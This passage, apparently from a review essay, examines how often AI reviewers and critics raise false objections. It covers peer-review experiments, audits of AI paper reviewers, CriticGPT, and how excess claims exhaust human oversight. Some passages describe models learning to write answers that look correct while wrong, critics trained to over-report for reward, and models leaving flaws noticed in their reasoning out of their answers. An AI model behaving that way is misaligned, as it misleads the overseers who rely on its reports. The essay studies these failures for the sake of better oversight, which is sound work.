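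In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) created an apparent flaw that they knew was false. They recruited 108 computer scientists, most of them doctoral students, to review an invented paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products in online shops. Half saw the main result as an animated graph, and the other half saw the graph stuck on its first frame, where the tool achieved almost nothing. After this second group had scored the paper, the experimenter told them that the animation had failed to load, showed them the working version and let them revise their scores.

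The trial tested for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate. Participants who had seen the frozen graph raised their average score from 5.5 to 5.9 out of 10, close to the other group's 6.0. The remaining difference was well within chance, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 15 of the 54 changed their overall score. The other 39 kept theirs, and it would have been wrong to take any of those unchanged scores as confirmation of the weak result.

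The frozen graph had lowered the average score by only half a point, so many of the 39 reviewers would have given the same score either way, and most were probably not being stubborn. They could also blame a technical fault for their original score. A reviewer who has to concede a point to the authors in writing may find it harder to change a score.

A reviewer's score after a rebuttal can be weak evidence of whether the objection was valid. Suppose, using invented rates, that half of all objections are invalid, and that reviewers raise their scores after 30% of the invalid ones and 20% of the valid ones. The probability that an objection was invalid then goes from 50% to 60% if the score rises, and to 47% if it doesn't. Estimating the real rates would require independent verdicts on the objections, which neither Gao and colleagues nor Kargaran and colleagues collected.

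### Correcting reviews before authors see them

Authors would save the most work if reviewers withdrew false objections before they reached them. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues tested a system that could have encouraged this. It used five linked calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to look for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted optional suggestions visible only to the reviewer and the organisers. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

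The experiment covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. It randomly assigned 22,467 reviews to a feedback group and the rest to a control group. In the feedback group, 18,946 reviews received suggestions. Most of the others needed none, and in 829 cases the feedback failed the system's own quality checks. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect because the first figure excludes reviews that were already good. Reviewers revised at least 22% of the whole feedback group, so the suggestions raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

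Reviewers adopted about 12,000 of nearly 70,000 suggestions. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. However, all of these pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions they received. Acceptance rates didn't change significantly.

Authors wrote rebuttals that were 48 words (6%) longer when the reviewer was in the feedback group. Thakkar and colleagues see this as a sign of greater engagement, and they may be right, since authors can do little with a vague complaint. The longer rebuttals are also extra work, because a specific objection gives authors more to answer.

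The experiment provides little evidence about whether AI can stop false objections. The system rarely commented on misunderstandings, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it. In one case, a reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models from Meta, and the system commented that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset instead. The authors could have answered the first question by pointing to a table, but the new one might require another experiment.

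Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had taken part. They welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to judge the paper. They would probably resist more if a system told them outright that an objection was false, even when the system was right.

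## How often AI reviewers of papers are wrong

Because a reviewer's score doesn't show whether an objection was valid, researchers test AI reviewers more directly. In one design, an experimenter plants errors in a paper, for example by changing a number or reversing a conclusion, and counts how many the AI reviewer reports. This measures recall but not precision, because the paper also has flaws of its own, and an objection that matches no planted error may be a false alarm or may identify one of those flaws. Measuring precision requires someone who understands the paper to judge every objection.

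*To Err Is Human* (2025) used both designs to test an AI checker on AI papers. To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers. To measure precision, they sampled 60 published papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, and judged all 316 of its flags themselves. They may have been lenient in judging their own tool, and the sample of 60 leaves out papers where the checker raised only minor points.

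Planted errors also need checking, because some turn out not to be errors, and an AI reviewer that rightly ignores one of these is scored as having missed an error. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields. The researchers examined 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous.

Planting errors in papers also raises the base rate of errors, which makes a critic's precision look better than it would on ordinary papers. Unaltered papers avoid this problem, but nobody can guarantee that they are free of errors.

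### An audit on unaltered papers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on four versions each of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. Three of the versions generally contained four planted errors each, such as an abstract that mentions 140 dwarf galaxies when the paper analyses 14. The fourth, the "clean" copy, was the original preprint, so it could still contain its authors' own mistakes.

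GPT-4.1 picked out the clear assertions of error in each review of a clean copy, leaving out tentative remarks and matters of interpretation. It sorted these flags into four types, which were checked in different ways. Two models compared citation flags with the cited papers, and a third broke ties. Computer code checked the numerical flags. Three models with access to the whole paper judged general issues, such as contradictions between sections. A module of Skepthical, an AI reviewer that the researchers had built and were testing alongside the others, checked the mathematics flags. Each flag was labelled a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous.

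The audit's false-positive rate is the share of all flags that are clearly false. Ambiguous flags count toward the total but not as false. If a system raised 100 flags, and five were clearly false and ten were ambiguous, its rate would be 5%, though up to 15% of its flags could be wrong.

By this measure most systems did well. Apart from two small open models that found almost none of the planted errors, every system stayed below 9% in astrophysics, and six of nine stayed below 10% in machine learning. The three exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (11.5%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (13.0%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (22.7%). Each worked alone with "structured" instructions, a 5,946-word prompt on what to check and how.

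A reviewer can also keep its false-positive rate low by raising few flags. The models with the lowest rates had a one-sentence prompt and raised almost no flags about mathematics or numbers. In astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 1.0% with that prompt but found only 37% of the planted errors. The table shows how much the prompt mattered for GPT-5.5.

| Prompt for GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics: planted errors found | Astrophysics: flags judged false | Machine learning: planted errors found | Machine learning: flags judged false |
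|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 words | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| 471 words | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| 5,946 words | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |

The 471-word prompt listed the kinds of error to look for but gave little guidance on how to check them. In astrophysics, AI reviewers found more planted errors with it than with the long prompt, but their share of false flags was five times as high. A benchmark that measured only recall would have scored the shorter prompt higher.

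The judges' verdicts are less certain than the percentages make them seem. Their votes correlated at 0.90 or more when they decided whether a review had found a planted error, because they had a list of the errors to compare it with. The correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58 when they decided whether a general flag on a clean copy was false. The researchers checked verdicts on planted errors against a human's for one paper, but did not check verdicts on general flags. If the judges accepted false claims too readily, as GPT-5 did with the HackerOne reports, the real rates of false flags are higher.

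### False flags per paper

The number of false flags matters more to an author than their share of all flags. On the 15 clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the one-sentence prompt raised 131 flags, 12 of them judged false, or 8.7 flags per paper with 0.8 false. With the long prompt it raised 69 flags, nine of them judged false, or 4.6 per paper with 0.6 false. The false share rose from 9% to 13%, but the author had fewer false flags to refute and about half as many flags to judge. With so few false flags, the differences in their share and number could both be due to chance, but the example shows that the two can move in opposite directions.

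If false flags fell on papers at random, an average of 0.6 per paper would mean that about 45% of papers received at least one. At that rate, the 40,559 papers that Gusev collected from ICLR 2027 would receive about 24,000 false flags. Skepthical did better in the audit, where about four of its 99 flags on the machine-learning papers were false, or one for every four papers. These figures exclude the tentative remarks that GPT-4.1 had dropped, which an author would still have to read.

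The share of flags that were false also varied widely by type. When flags from the systems built on leading models were pooled, 30% of those about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of those about general issues. Mathematics flags made up half of all false positives in both fields.

Suppose a system raises 100 flags on machine-learning papers, 92 about general issues and eight about mathematics. At the pooled rates, about three of the general flags and five of the mathematical ones would be false, so the overall rate would be only 8%. Suppose also that a general flag takes five minutes to judge and a mathematical one takes 45, because someone has to redo the derivation (both times are invented). The eight mathematical flags would then take 44% of the adjudicator's time. On average, it would take just over five minutes to find a valid general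 flag and well over two hours to find a valid mathematical one.

A low base rate probably explains part of this, since the machine-learning papers had a median of only five displayed equations and most of those were presumably right. Poor recall doesn't explain it, because GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 91% of the mathematical errors planted in these papers. But the mathematics verdicts also depend on Skepthical's module, so if it wrongly cleared some faulty equations, the 67% is too high. Skepthical may also have an advantage, since its own mathematics flags went back to the same module for judgment.

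Zubeldia and colleagues report computing costs of $0.33 to $2.41 per paper for the review systems that ran on commercial models. No people judged the flags, so the audit has no data on how long adjudication takes. Its verdicts also don't separate important flaws from trivial ones. The planted errors included typos such as "affect" for "effect", and a correct flag about a typo counts as a confirmed issue. This may be one reason so few general flags were false.

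### What 45 scientists accepted

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each scientist assessed criticisms of papers in their own field. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers, and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers read the same early version of each manuscript as the human reviewers and could also inspect the supplementary files and code.

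The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct, and were to reject it if it was unclear or they had even slight doubt. They rated the correct ones as significant, marginally significant or not significant, then decided whether those at least marginally significant had enough evidence. A criticism with the top rating on all three questions was "fully positive". For each paper, the scientist also named the best and the worst human reviewer. The last column of the table shows the number of incorrect criticisms divided by the 109 assessments the scientists completed.

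| Reviewer | Correct | Fully positive | Incorrect criticisms per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 0.7 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% | 1.1 |

The AI reviewers' criticisms were wrong more often than the best human reviewer's, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, important and well supported. The AI reviewers made no more incorrect criticisms per review than the best human reviewer, because they made fewer criticisms overall. Their instructions allowed at most five per paper, sorted by importance, while human reviewers averaged 8.8 and included small corrections. The limit probably raised the AI reviewers' ratings for significance, and without it they might have made more incorrect criticisms per review.

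Later tests in the same study give mixed evidence about the limit. An AI judge, which agreed with the scientists about as often as they agreed with each other, assessed newer reviewers on 78 of the papers. Claude Opus 4.7 with a limit of five wrote 4.7 criticisms per paper, and 71% were fully positive. OpenAIReview, a reviewing system that used the same model without a limit, wrote 18.6 per paper, and 58% were fully positive. A paper's author would get about seven more good criticisms from OpenAIReview, along with six or seven more that failed at least one test. But when Kim and colleagues raised the limit for GPT-5.4 from five to 15 on their own reviewing platform, it wrote twice as many criticisms and the share of good ones stayed at about 95%.

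### When the experts disagree

Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on correctness in 86% of cases, but both accepted most criticisms, so they would have agreed most of the time even if they had chosen which ones to reject at random. The published figures imply that, of the 165 criticisms at least one scientist rejected, both rejected only 36. They disagreed on the other 129, so whether each of those counts as a false alarm depends on which scientist the editor asks.

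The two scientists disagreed more about criticisms by human reviewers. Both rejected about 25 of the 340 AI criticisms in this sample, or 7%, but only about 11 of the 568 human ones, or 2%. Counting only errors that both scientists agreed on makes the AI reviewers look worse relative to humans than the table does. The result also suggests that many AI errors are easy for an expert to recognise.

In 37 of the 260 comments about the weaknesses of AI reviewers, scientists complained that the AI had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models. The paper described the correction, with an equation, in lines 489 to 496. An author can refute that claim by giving the line numbers.

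The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because collaborations at CERN keep such material internally. An adjudicator without that background could easily accept the claim. An outsider might also think the field ought to publish more, so the dispute is partly about how much detail papers should be expected to publish.

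The scientists agreed even less about importance, choosing the same one of the three levels in only 60% of cases. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue that when reviewers decide, they have no reliable ground truth for a paper's significance or novelty and only limited evidence about its technical soundness. A more accurate critic wouldn't remove such disagreements, and someone would still have to spend time on them.

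A critic's precision can depend heavily on what counts as a good point. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) collected 23,215 points from human and AI reviews of 989 ICLR submissions. It counted a point as good only if its premises were correct and it raised at least a moderate concern about one of the submission's main claims or its central evidence. GPT-5.4 labelled 27% of the points as meeting both conditions, 28% as sound but not substantial enough, and 45% as not sound. On a subset of 226 points, it agreed with three human experts about as well as they agreed with one another.

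By the same standard, Claude Opus 5, a newer Anthropic model, had a precision of 29% with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 27% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A correct remark about a minor matter also fails this standard, so the other seven in ten points were not necessarily false. Ryu and colleagues also treated points of uncertain soundness as unsound, and they studied conference submissions rather than papers that a *Nature* journal went on to publish. These figures therefore can't be compared directly with the 82–86% of AI criticisms that the 45 scientists called correct.

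### The time an expert needs

Kim and colleagues also recorded how long the scientists worked, so theirs is the only one of these studies that can be used to estimate adjudication time. The scientists spent 469 hours in total, or 4.3 hours on each of the 109 assessments, though Kim and colleagues elsewhere give the average as about three hours. Including second opinions, the scientists gave 3,868 sets of ratings, so each set took between five and seven minutes.

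That time includes reading the paper, but the scientists spread the reading over about 35 criticisms. Someone judging a single criticism of an unfamiliar paper would need much longer. An author already knows the paper and might need less time, but then has to write an answer. The study doesn't give separate times for correct and incorrect criticisms, so it can't show whether incorrect ones take longer to judge.

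Criticisms based on a paper's code may be especially slow to check, because the person judging them may have to open the same code. In 28 comments, the scientists praised the AI reviewers for inspecting code, and one expert remarked that doing so regularly would take too much time.

### 441 findings nobody judged

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so Litvak also deleted information, including a sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. An AI model then compared each system's findings with the list of planted errors, and Litvak spot-checked a few results.

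| System | Planted errors caught | Findings per paper | Findings per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 51 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 70 | 10.7 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 31 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 23 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 20 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 13 | 4.2 |

The best system caught 71 errors and made 512 findings. If each catch corresponds to one finding, nobody judged the other 441. The system's precision could be anywhere from 14%, if all of those are false alarms, to 100%, if all are real flaws in the original papers. The audit's rates can't narrow this range because they cover only clear assertions of error. GPT-5.5 made fewer than nine of those per machine-learning paper in the audit, but more than fifty findings per paper here. Litvak acknowledges that measuring precision would require experts to verify each flagged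 issue.

The benchmark also doesn't record how long the findings took to judge or how important they were, but it does give prices. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.5 cost about four cents in computing for each planted error it caught. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service, cost $8.77 per error, about 200 times as much. If a person then judged the findings, at five minutes each and $100 an hour, that would add about $60 for each planted error GPT-5.5 caught and $45 for each one Refine.ink caught. Refine.ink would then be slightly cheaper overall, at about $53 per error. Claude Opus 4.8 would be cheaper than either, at $36, but it caught fewer errors. This calculation leaves out real flaws that weren't planted, so it overstates the cost of systems that found many of them.

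Catching more errors also meant more findings to judge. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning caught 19 more planted errors than Claude Opus 4.8 but made 285 more findings, or 15 for each extra error. Pooling the output of every system raised the number caught to 93, and the remaining seven were all omissions. The systems in Litvak's published table together produced 3,641 findings, or 364 for each paper, many of them presumably duplicates. To benefit from the whole pool, an author would have to merge those findings and then judge what was left.

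## AI critics that help people supervise models

The people who rate a language model's answers usually see them for the first time, whereas an author who receives objections to a paper already knows the paper. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers pay these raters to score or compare answers, train a reward model to predict the ratings, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high predicted ratings. If raters overlook an error, training rewards it, and the model can learn to write answers that look right even when they are wrong. Developers train AI critics in the hope of showing raters errors they would otherwise miss.

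An AI critic helps only if judging its criticisms is easier than judging the whole answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of code, where verifying a bug is easier than finding one. That holds for real bugs, but bugs the critic has invented can be hard to rule out.

### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

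They then asked human labelers to list as many faults as they could in summaries written by the model, by people doing their best, and by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. For half of the summaries, the labeler also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by its estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt any of them with a click. The model had to produce critiques even for a perfect summary, so this estimate was the labelers' main guide to which critiques to ignore.

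Labelers found about 50% more faults with help, most of them minor. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

A labeler who sees eight critiques might accept false ones. To test this, the researchers asked the writers of the misleading summaries to describe the flaw they had hidden and to judge the labelers' criticisms. Labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The writers considered 71% of the labelers' criticisms valid with the critiques and 73% without, so precision hardly changed. The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, which means more work for anyone checking the labelers' lists. The writers may have been too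 strict, since they were judging criticism of their own summaries.

Labelers who saw the model's critiques took about as long as those who didn't. They adopted about as many of these critiques as unassisted labelers found alone, an average of less than one per misleading summary. They therefore passed over most of the critiques they saw, some of which probably repeated a point they had already made. Judging a critique probably took little time here because the source texts ran to only a few thousand words and needed no special knowledge.

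### CriticGPT

Two years later, another OpenAI team applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT from a model in the GPT-4 family. It read a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, quoted passages from the answer and commented on each.

The team needed code with known errors, so it paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. A second collection contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and a rater had noticed. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find. The natural ones were closer to the errors raters meet in practice, but probably easier to find than average because someone had already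 caught them.

Contractors compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what wrote them. For inserted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. For natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons and to human ones in 62.8%. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each critique. They made fewer comments than the models, and some didn't know the relevant software libraries.

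CriticGPT invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than people did, though substantially less often than ChatGPT. One program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir", so it checked that the file's path began with that text. CriticGPT correctly warned that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It also warned that opening the file only for reading could create vulnerabilities, a claim McAleese and colleagues consider overstated.

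Contractors judged whether a critique contained any invented problems, not how many. By this measure, longer critiques look worse even if each comment is equally reliable. If each comment has an independent 10% chance of being false, 19% of critiques with two comments will contain a false one, compared with 34% of those with four. Contractors also agreed with each other less often about whether a problem was invented than about whether a critique had caught the known bug.

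The team then gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a draft to edit. They often removed comments, and less often added new ones. Together, the contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did but more than people working without help, so the contractors probably missed some of CriticGPT's false claims.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the example with the critique at hand, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave such low ratings to only 6% of the supposedly flawless examples. A reviewer would therefore need about four reviews to find a serious problem with CriticGPT's help and about 17 without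 it. However, a persuasive false critique could also have led contractors to lower a rating.

In one experiment, contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two programs correctly solved a hard programming contest problem, without running either. Critiques of both programs did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the bugs were too difficult for the critic, because they had generated many programs to find these hard pairs but only one critique of each program. The experiment tested whether people reached the right verdict, which matters more for training than the number of bugs in a critique.

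### A bonus for every comment

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more comments were more likely to catch a given bug but also to contain false or trivial claims. They used a search method to choose between short and long critiques without retraining the critic.

The search begins by forcing the critic to quote a passage from the answer, so that it has to comment on something. The critic writes four different critiques from that point, and the reward model scores them. The search keeps the best two, forces each to quote another passage, and generates four continuations of each. After four rounds it has 28 critiques. It then selects the one with the highest value of

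reward-model score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

With a larger bonus, the search selects longer critiques. The team tried four settings, which gave averages of two to five quoted passages, and used the one that averaged four for most experiments.

Suppose a program has five flaws and the search has produced three critiques. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Critique | Comments | Valid comments | Reward-model score | Total with bonus 0.1 | Total with bonus 0.2 | Total with bonus 0.3 |
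|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Long | 7 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

With a bonus of 0.1, the search selects the short critique, which has 100% precision and 40% recall. With 0.2, it selects the medium one, which has 75% precision and 60% recall. With 0.3, it selects the long one, which has 57% precision and 80% recall. Raising the bonus from 0.1 to 0.2 adds one real flaw and one false alarm to the selected critique, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 adds one more real flaw and two more false alarms.

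The search adds a bonus to the score for every quoted passage, whether or not the comment is true. Only the reward model can penalise false comments, and it was trained on the judgments of contractors who often disagreed about which problems were invented. If it fails to recognise a false comment, that comment raises the total score.

McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for training because collecting ratings and training a separate model at each setting was too expensive. The best setting also depends on how long raters take to reject a false comment, which the formula doesn't include.

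### Rewards for reporting too much

A critic can learn to over-report if its training penalises missed flaws but not false alarms. Suppose it suspects a flaw and has a probability *q* of being right. It earns *g* points for a valid claim and loses *m* points for leaving out a real flaw and *k* points for a false claim. On average, reporting the suspicion earns *qg* − (1−*q*)*k*, and leaving it out earns −*qm*. Reporting is therefore better when

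q > k / (g + m + k).

If *g* and *m* are both 1 and the penalty for a false claim is two points, the critic should report a suspicion only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of half a point, the threshold falls to 20%. With no penalty, the critic does best by reporting every suspicion, like the bounty hunter in Laszka and colleagues' model.

A developer could choose the penalty to reflect the adjudicator's time. Suppose the critic loses *c*, the value of the time needed to judge a claim, for every claim it makes, and gains *B*, the benefit of catching the flaw, for every valid one. If a claim has probability *q* of being valid, the critic gains on average by reporting it when *qB* exceeds *c*, which is also when the claim is worth judging. A critic trained this way would still make many false claims when missing a flaw would do great harm.

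False claims are hard to recognise during training. As in the tests of AI reviewers, a developer who plants a bug can check whether the critic found it, but not whether its other comments are false. The simplest reward depends only on whether the critic finds the planted bug, which sets *k* to zero.

CriticGPT's training used a different reward. Contractors ranked whole critiques and were told to prefer accurate, concise ones without trivial points. After reinforcement learning, but before the team added the search, the critic was more conservative, with much higher precision and lower recall. On natural bugs, it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, partly because it had less training. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always lead to over-reporting. The team didn't try a reward that ignored false alarms, so its results don't show how much over-reporting such a reward would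 cause.

Testing critics on pairs, each made up of a sound piece of work and a copy with one inserted flaw, can expose over-reporting. Suppose that, on 100 pairs, one critic flags everything, while another flags 60 of the flawed copies and five of the sound originals. On the flawed copies alone, the first critic scores 100% and the second 60%. Over all 200 items, the first judges 100 correctly and the second 155. The two versions in each pair have nearly the same subject, length and style, so a critic can't rely on those to tell them apart.

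Clean examples could teach a critic when to report nothing, but training critics on sound work is harder than testing them on it. Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained an inserted bug. Contractors agreed less about critiques of unmodified code, and a version of the critic trained only on unmodified code performed badly.

### False alarms on sound requests

Two benchmarks from researchers at Jilin University in China use such pairs to test whether a model points out a flaw in a user's request without being asked to look for one. A critic told to find flaws would probably report more of them, so these rates don't apply directly to critics.

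In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) altered questions that combined text and images, for example by making the text contradict the picture or by obscuring a detail needed for the answer. Some of the supposedly sound originals were also ambiguous or contradictory, so the researchers kept only the 639 pairs of original and altered questions whose original passed two separate checks. The table shows results for five of the seven models they tested on these pairs. The last column applies the same rates to a setting where only 5% of requests are flawed.

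| Model | Flawed requests flagged | Sound requests flagged | Correct flags if half of requests are flawed | Correct flags if 5% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.8% | 18.8% | 76% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.6% | 21.8% | 71% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 1.6% | 96% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 1.3% | 97% | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.2% | 0.9% | 96% | 59% |

Alibaba's large Qwen model found the most flaws. If 50 of 1,000 requests were flawed, it would flag 29 of the flawed requests and 179 sound ones, while Claude would flag 20 flawed requests and 15 sound ones. A reviewer who switched from Claude to Qwen would catch about ten more flaws but have to dismiss about 164 more false alarms.

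Li and colleagues also report F1, a common score that combines precision and recall. Qwen scored higher than Claude, 66 to 56, because half of the requests in the test were flawed. A developer who chose a critic by F1 could pick the one that gives reviewers far more work when few requests are flawed.

Higher recall doesn't always bring more false alarms. The large Qwen model had higher recall and fewer false alarms than the small one. In the other benchmark, false alarms were rare across all the models combined, but the models also failed to give many of the warnings that users needed.

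*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations. In one example, a user wants a book with a font larger than 12 points, but the available data don't include font sizes. A model fails if it recommends a book anyway and makes up the size. Across 400 pairs of clean and flawed requests, the models wrongly flagged the clean request in only 24 of 4,400 cases (0.55%), but they missed about half of the flawed ones. If 5% of requests were flawed, about 83% of flags would be correct at these rates.

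The clean requests may have been easier to accept than real ones. A language model wrote them to be answerable from the supplied data, and another model reviewed them. Real users often leave something out. In the full benchmark, the tested models detected only 10% of the requests that didn't give enough information to choose a suitable item, compared with 77% of those that depended on unavailable information.

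The models identified some of the missed flaws in their written reasoning but left them out of their answers. Chen and colleagues could read the reasoning of seven models, which left out 27% of the flaws they had identified there. In a similar analysis of five models, Li and colleagues found an average of 46%. Developers might improve recall by training models to mention these flaws. But models can also raise suspicions in their reasoning and later drop them for good reason, and reporting those would add false alarms.

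### Finding the right flaw

A critic can correctly judge that an answer is wrong but misidentify the error, so *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tests the two abilities separately. It contains five datasets of correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and several specialised subjects, including Lojban, a constructed language. Experts either checked that a solution was correct or identified its errors. For most of the datasets, a model first had to decide whether a solution was flawed and then name the error.

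On difficult science questions, GPT-4o distinguished correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at naming the error. If an adjudicator or a training reward checked only whether the critic was right to reject a solution, it would count GPT-4o's correct rejections as successes even when the explanations were wrong.

In one of the programming tests, which resembles adjudication, the model reads a program and an argument that the program is correct or faulty, then decides whether the argument's conclusion is right. The best model had an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.89 for a human expert. When an argument was wrong, the best model identified the error 77% of the time and the expert 60%.

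The best model and the expert both did much worse when an argument reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons, as when a critic correctly calls a program faulty but blames the wrong line. The model identified the problem with the argument in 40% of these cases and the expert in 26%. The experts often disagreed with one another, so some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable alternative explanations. But the low scores suggest that an adjudicator who knows a program is broken may accept a wrong explanation of why.

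### Checking an answer after seeing it

Seeing an AI system's answer first may also make people judge a claim less critically. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias* using answers to questions, so their results apply to critiques only by analogy. They hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 two-choice questions each, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. The participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about twenty minutes before giving a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

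After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. They got 73–74% of the questions right, slightly less than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%. Two of the ten did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two did worse than almost all of the 106.

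Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any part of GPT-4's reasoning. A translation may be wrong because of a single word, and someone who looks up the other words will find that GPT-4 explained each of them correctly. A false bug report can mislead a reviewer in the same way. The WebSocket report sent to curl, for example, described a nonexistent overflow in a real line of code.

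Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, such as what a particular Lojban word meant. The list didn't improve their accuracy. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the list got 72% correct, compared with 74% for the others. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers changed the instructions and paid $15 for each correct answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help, so some participants may have spent their limited time on unhelpful ones.

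An earlier experiment in the same study had a more encouraging result. Half of the 192 participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before they questioned a language model. They were no more accurate overall than the other half, but they were right more often when the model's own answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

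None of these experiments reported how long it takes to judge a single critique. Saunders and colleagues compared whole tasks, McAleese and colleagues' fifty minutes was the time contractors typically took to write a critique, and Recchia and colleagues told participants to aim for twenty minutes of research. Whether a critic saves work could depend on the time needed to judge its critiques. If a reviewer needed five minutes to confirm a valid comment and twenty to dismiss a false one, a critique with three valid comments and one false one would take 35 minutes to judge. A critique with one valid comment and three false ones would take 65 minutes, longer than McAleese and colleagues' contractors typically needed to write a whole critique.

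## How too many claims weaken oversight

Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for judging claims, and 100 claims arrive that each need half an hour of careful work, or 50 hours in total. The team can judge 80 claims properly and leave 20 unread, in which case its oversight is exhausted, or it can hurry through all 100 at 24 minutes each and make more mistakes, so that its oversight is degraded. *Flow-by-Flow* derives both outcomes from one ratio, the time reviewers have divided by the time the work needs, which is 80% here.

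A team too exhausted to read every claim is easier to notice than one whose judgement has worsened, because unread claims pile up. The team with worse judgement still closes every claim on time, so its records look normal until someone checks the verdicts.

### Claims that wait

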